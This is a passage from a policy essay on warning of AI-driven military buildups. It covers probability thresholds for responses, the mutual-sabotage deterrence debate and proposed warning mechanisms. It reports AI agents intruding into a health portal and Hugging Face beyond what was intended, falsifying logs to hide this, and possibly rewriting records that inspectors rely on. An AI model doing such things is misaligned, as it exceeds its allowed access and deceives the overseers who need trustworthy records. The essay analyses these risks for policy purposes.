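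The intrusion is very weak evidence of an AI-driven buildup. The agent was looking for a statistic, and OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records or kept its access to the portal. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The case does show that an AI system can go beyond what its developer intended without the developer noticing for almost two months. A buildup might not stay hidden as long, because the intrusion was brief, while a buildup would leave months of orders, payments and messages for somebody to notice. But most of those records would look like normal business, and staff might have no reason to search them.

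American officials have said more in public about related dangers than about how they would recognize a buildup. In an October interview, Clayton talked about espionage, protecting power and water systems, and staying ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The journalist Klippenstein (2026) concludes in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. That view may well be right, but it could lead them to divide the evidence among their China, cyber and weapons analysts, with nobody responsible for putting it together.

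RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven crisis games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as American policymakers. In the games, China exploited public anger over AI and then attacked AI facilities, and the players struggled to work out in time who was responsible. RAND recommends that the government get a better view of what the leading AI developers are doing. The games tested the response to a foreign campaign, so they can't show how well officials would recognize a buildup, but that view would help officials both respond to a campaign and recognize a buildup.

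## How to set warning rules for AI when both errors are costly

A government that can't tell whether a rival's data centres hide a military buildup still has to decide what to do about them. If it waits and the buildup is real, the balance of power may change before it has time to respond. If it acts and the data centres are commercial, it may start a war or halt useful work for nothing.

People disagree about how bad a missed buildup would be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Its main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), adds that a country with sole control of superintelligence might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.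 The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this because no country could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the target could use decoys and keep its nuclear controls off any network.

### A ladder of responses

The warning threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. A government with several possible responses should apply this test to each step up, comparing the cost the step adds with the extra loss it averts. The numbers in the table are illustrative and based on an assumed loss of 1,000 from an unanswered buildup.

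| Step | Added cost | Added loss averted if the buildup is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection and intelligence work | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| A short pause by both countries in training their largest AI models | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Sanctions on chips and equipment | 45 | 150 | 30% |
| An attack on the data centres | 360 | 400 | 90% |

Suppose analysts start with a 2 percent suspicion and then see a sign that is three times as likely in a real buildup as in a harmless one. The probability rises to about 6 percent, which justifies only more inspection. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 16 percent, enough for a pause. A single sign would have to be 441 times as likely in a real buildup as in a harmless one to justify an attack.

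A government can also undo the lower steps more easily. It can withdraw inspectors or let companies resume training, but it cannot reverse a missile strike. Inspection also produces better evidence for the next decision, a benefit the table leaves out.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed losses. If Fearon is right and every loss in the table is a fifth as large, inspection is justified at a probability of at least 5 percent and a pause at 50 percent or more, while sanctions and an attack are not justified even if the buildup is certain. Under the original numbers, an attack is not justified at any probability if the resulting war would add more than 40 to its cost.

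Speed has the opposite effect. If a buildup grows so fast that the first three steps would come too late, a government can only attack or do nothing. An attack that causes a loss of 360 but could still avert a loss of 850 is then worthwhile once the probability that the threat is real reaches about 42 percent. A government that did the arithmetic correctly could therefore attack even when the buildup was probably harmless.

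### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments will be tempted to attack each other's AI projects anyway, and they want to turn this temptation into a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Since each side knows this, neither should make the bid.

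For this to work, each government must recognize a dangerous project in time. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and design their own successors. Observers would have to distinguish this from research in which AI only helps people, and distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. To do so, they would have to determine what a site is for, how capable its software is and who is in charge. The first distinction is hard to draw. For example, Anthropic reports that the share of its research led by Claude rose steeply during 2026, but there was no obvious point during that rise for a foreign government to object.

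In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a possible misreading. In his scenario, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials conclude that it is surging ahead and activate their plans for sabotage.

The Iraq case suggests how such a mistake could reinforce itself. Washington might first demand an inspection, and China might refuse because inspectors would see commercial and military secrets. American officials could take the refusal as a sign of guilt, as they took Saddam's obstruction, and damage a data centre with a cyberattack. China would then probably move its computing to better-protected sites. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that hardens its project and rejects transparency would give "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. But an innocent country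 would also protect itself after an attack. If 90 percent of guilty countries and 80 percent of innocent ones would do so, this response should raise a 30 percent suspicion of guilt to only about 33 percent.

Arnold also fears that each side will feel pressure to strike first, because it expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a government might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never possible.

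Many critics focus on the red line, the act that is supposed to trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that observers can monitor the red line. MIRI thinks they could not, because a recursion might move too quickly to detect or a rival might approach it in steps too small to justify a response. It also finds the plan circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but may need inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

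Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test where that line is. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely whether or not anyone adopted MAIM.

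They are right that a vague threat can make a rival careful, but vagueness does nothing to prevent a false alarm. Their example avoids the observer's problem, because a government knows when its power grid has failed but may not know when a foreign company's research has stopped depending on people.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI says developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy. It estimates that Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, hit only about 11 percent of those it could have. In the war games described in MIRI's essay, covert sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but did not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful and that a determined rival would have to divert resources to protect itself. Their answer is fair, but on the ladder, sabotage that only delays a buildup averts less of the loss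 and so needs stronger evidence.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the scheme also needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet vulnerable enough for rival governments to look inside and sabotage them. The threat can restrain only leaders who know about it and believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) repeats a warning from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

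In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability that the whole argument holds, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack effectively enough to cause a delay of at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but listing them separately helps show where people disagree. Someone who thinks a threatened United States would escalate could accept the first two estimates but should reject the third.

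Other researchers would rather make an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. If resilience halved the extra loss that an attack could avert, from 400 to 200, an attack that caused a loss of 360 would never be worthwhile. This approach conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters warn against hardening AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Resilience makes a false alarm less likely to end in an attack, but it would also protect a project that really was dangerous.

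### Proposals for better warning

Two proposals deal with evidence that nobody has put together. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the American cyber defence agency, wants the government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the AI companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, and a single White House official would have to decide what to do next. According to the article, this would need no new agency or law.

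The council would address the main fault Wohlstetter found at Pearl Harbor, and it could have alerted officials sooner to the intrusion into the Australian health portal, though only after OpenAI had recognized it. Its weakness is that it would start each week by asking what the most dangerous plausible story behind the signals could be. KGB officers collecting signs for Operation RYaN worked from a similar question, and analysts in 2002 leaned towards the worst case on Iraq. Weighing the evidence against each scenario would help. The council should also count how many of its past alarms came to nothing, so that the official can judge the next one.

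The other proposal would put outside evaluators inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could check figures that outsiders must now take on trust, such as the share of research led by AI, and they might notice an incident before the company reported it. But they would see only companies that let them in, so they could say little about a secret government project or a foreign one. Somebody must also be responsible for acting on what they find, whereas nobody was responsible for checking Curveball.

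Better evidence is little use if leaders have no plan for responding to it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that policymakers could see many of the trends behind recent crises but mostly failed to plan for their hardest consequences. They want Washington to prepare now for AI-driven crises, whatever it thinks of AI's prospects. This would correct the failure of 1998, when nobody in the American government had planned for an Indian nuclear test. But officials would still not know whether a buildup was under way, and analysts might carry the worst-case assumption into their estimates. Planners can reasonably assume the worst when they store spare equipment, but an analyst who does so when estimating a probability will mislead anyone using that estimate to decide on an attack.

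Langan Riekhof and Lin focus more on how governments think about new technology. They blame the surprise over DeepSeek partly on officials who rarely talked to researchers, and partly on a failure to imagine that Chinese engineers, short of the best chips, would write software to suit the chips they had. They suggest asking scientists to work on a problem under a rival's constraints, which should reduce mirror-imaging. They also want a devil's advocate for policymakers, and reviews that ask why leaders ignored a warning as well as why analysts failed to give one. These two proposals address the failure Betts thought most common. But their framework, published in May 2026 as a starting point for discussion, offers many ways to imagine surprises and little help in choosing which to act on. The experiments on role-played dissent also give reason to doubt that a devil's advocate would change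 many minds.

After a summit in September 2026, the White House said the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Two days later the governments were still developing the channel (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

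The September announcement left important details open. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

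The channel would be most useful for stopping one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the 1950s, the American Watch Committee similarly had to know about American operations before it could interpret Soviet alerts. But a government hiding a buildup would not report it, and one that had launched a deliberate attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Such denials would be no more reliable than India's assurances in 1998. Notices would be more useful if they came with evidence the other side could check, such as technical records of what the AI system had done.

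### Where the historical comparison fails

There are only eight main cases of failed warning, and they became famous because warning failed. Seven were misses and one, Iraq, was a false alarm, but that ratio doesn't show how often a warning of an AI-driven buildup would be right. Nobody has seen such a buildup, so there is no base rate either, and the 2 percent starting suspicion in the ladder example is a guess. If the right figure were 0.2 percent, the same two signs would raise it to only about 1.8 percent, and a pause would no longer be justified.

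Yamamoto, Sadat and Sinwar each planned an attack and had to tell subordinates what to do and when. A spy could steal such a plan, and an analyst who understood the leader could try to guess it. An AI-driven buildup might instead come from companies competing for customers, without anyone having decided on the result. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that technological disruption can occur "without human intention or direct involvement at all". In that case an analyst who looks for a hidden decision may find none and wrongly conclude that nothing dangerous is happening. There is a limited precedent for warning before a decision exists. In early August 1968 analysts could say that the Soviet army was ready to invade Czechoslovakia, although its leaders had not yet decided to.

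A buildup may also have no single moment of attack. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before the other country would not guarantee dominance, because dominance depends on the size of the gap between them. Without an attack or a date, it is hard to say when a warning came too late or to prove it wrong. A council could warn of a dangerous buildup every week for five years, and its critics and supporters might both claim they had been right. The ladder has the same problem because it assigns a probability to "a buildup", and people may disagree about whether one has happened. The slow transformations described in the CIA's training aid, such as an industrial revolution, may be a closer comparison than Pearl Harbor, but the study of warning offers much less guidance on them.

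Finally, AI systems may learn what observers measure. India needed a diplomatic protest and a photograph to find out which signs had given it away. An AI system might work this out from published inspection methods or from how its developers test it. It might also be able to change the evidence, since an AI system that helps to run a data centre may write the records that inspectors read. Egypt could disguise its bridges in 1973, but it could not rewrite the reports of the Israelis watching them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

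The possibility that an AI system could alter data on its company's own computers weakens every indicator that depends on them, including the figures that embedded evaluators would check. Measurements the system cannot alter, such as electricity meters read by outsiders, are more trustworthy but reveal little about what the software is doing.
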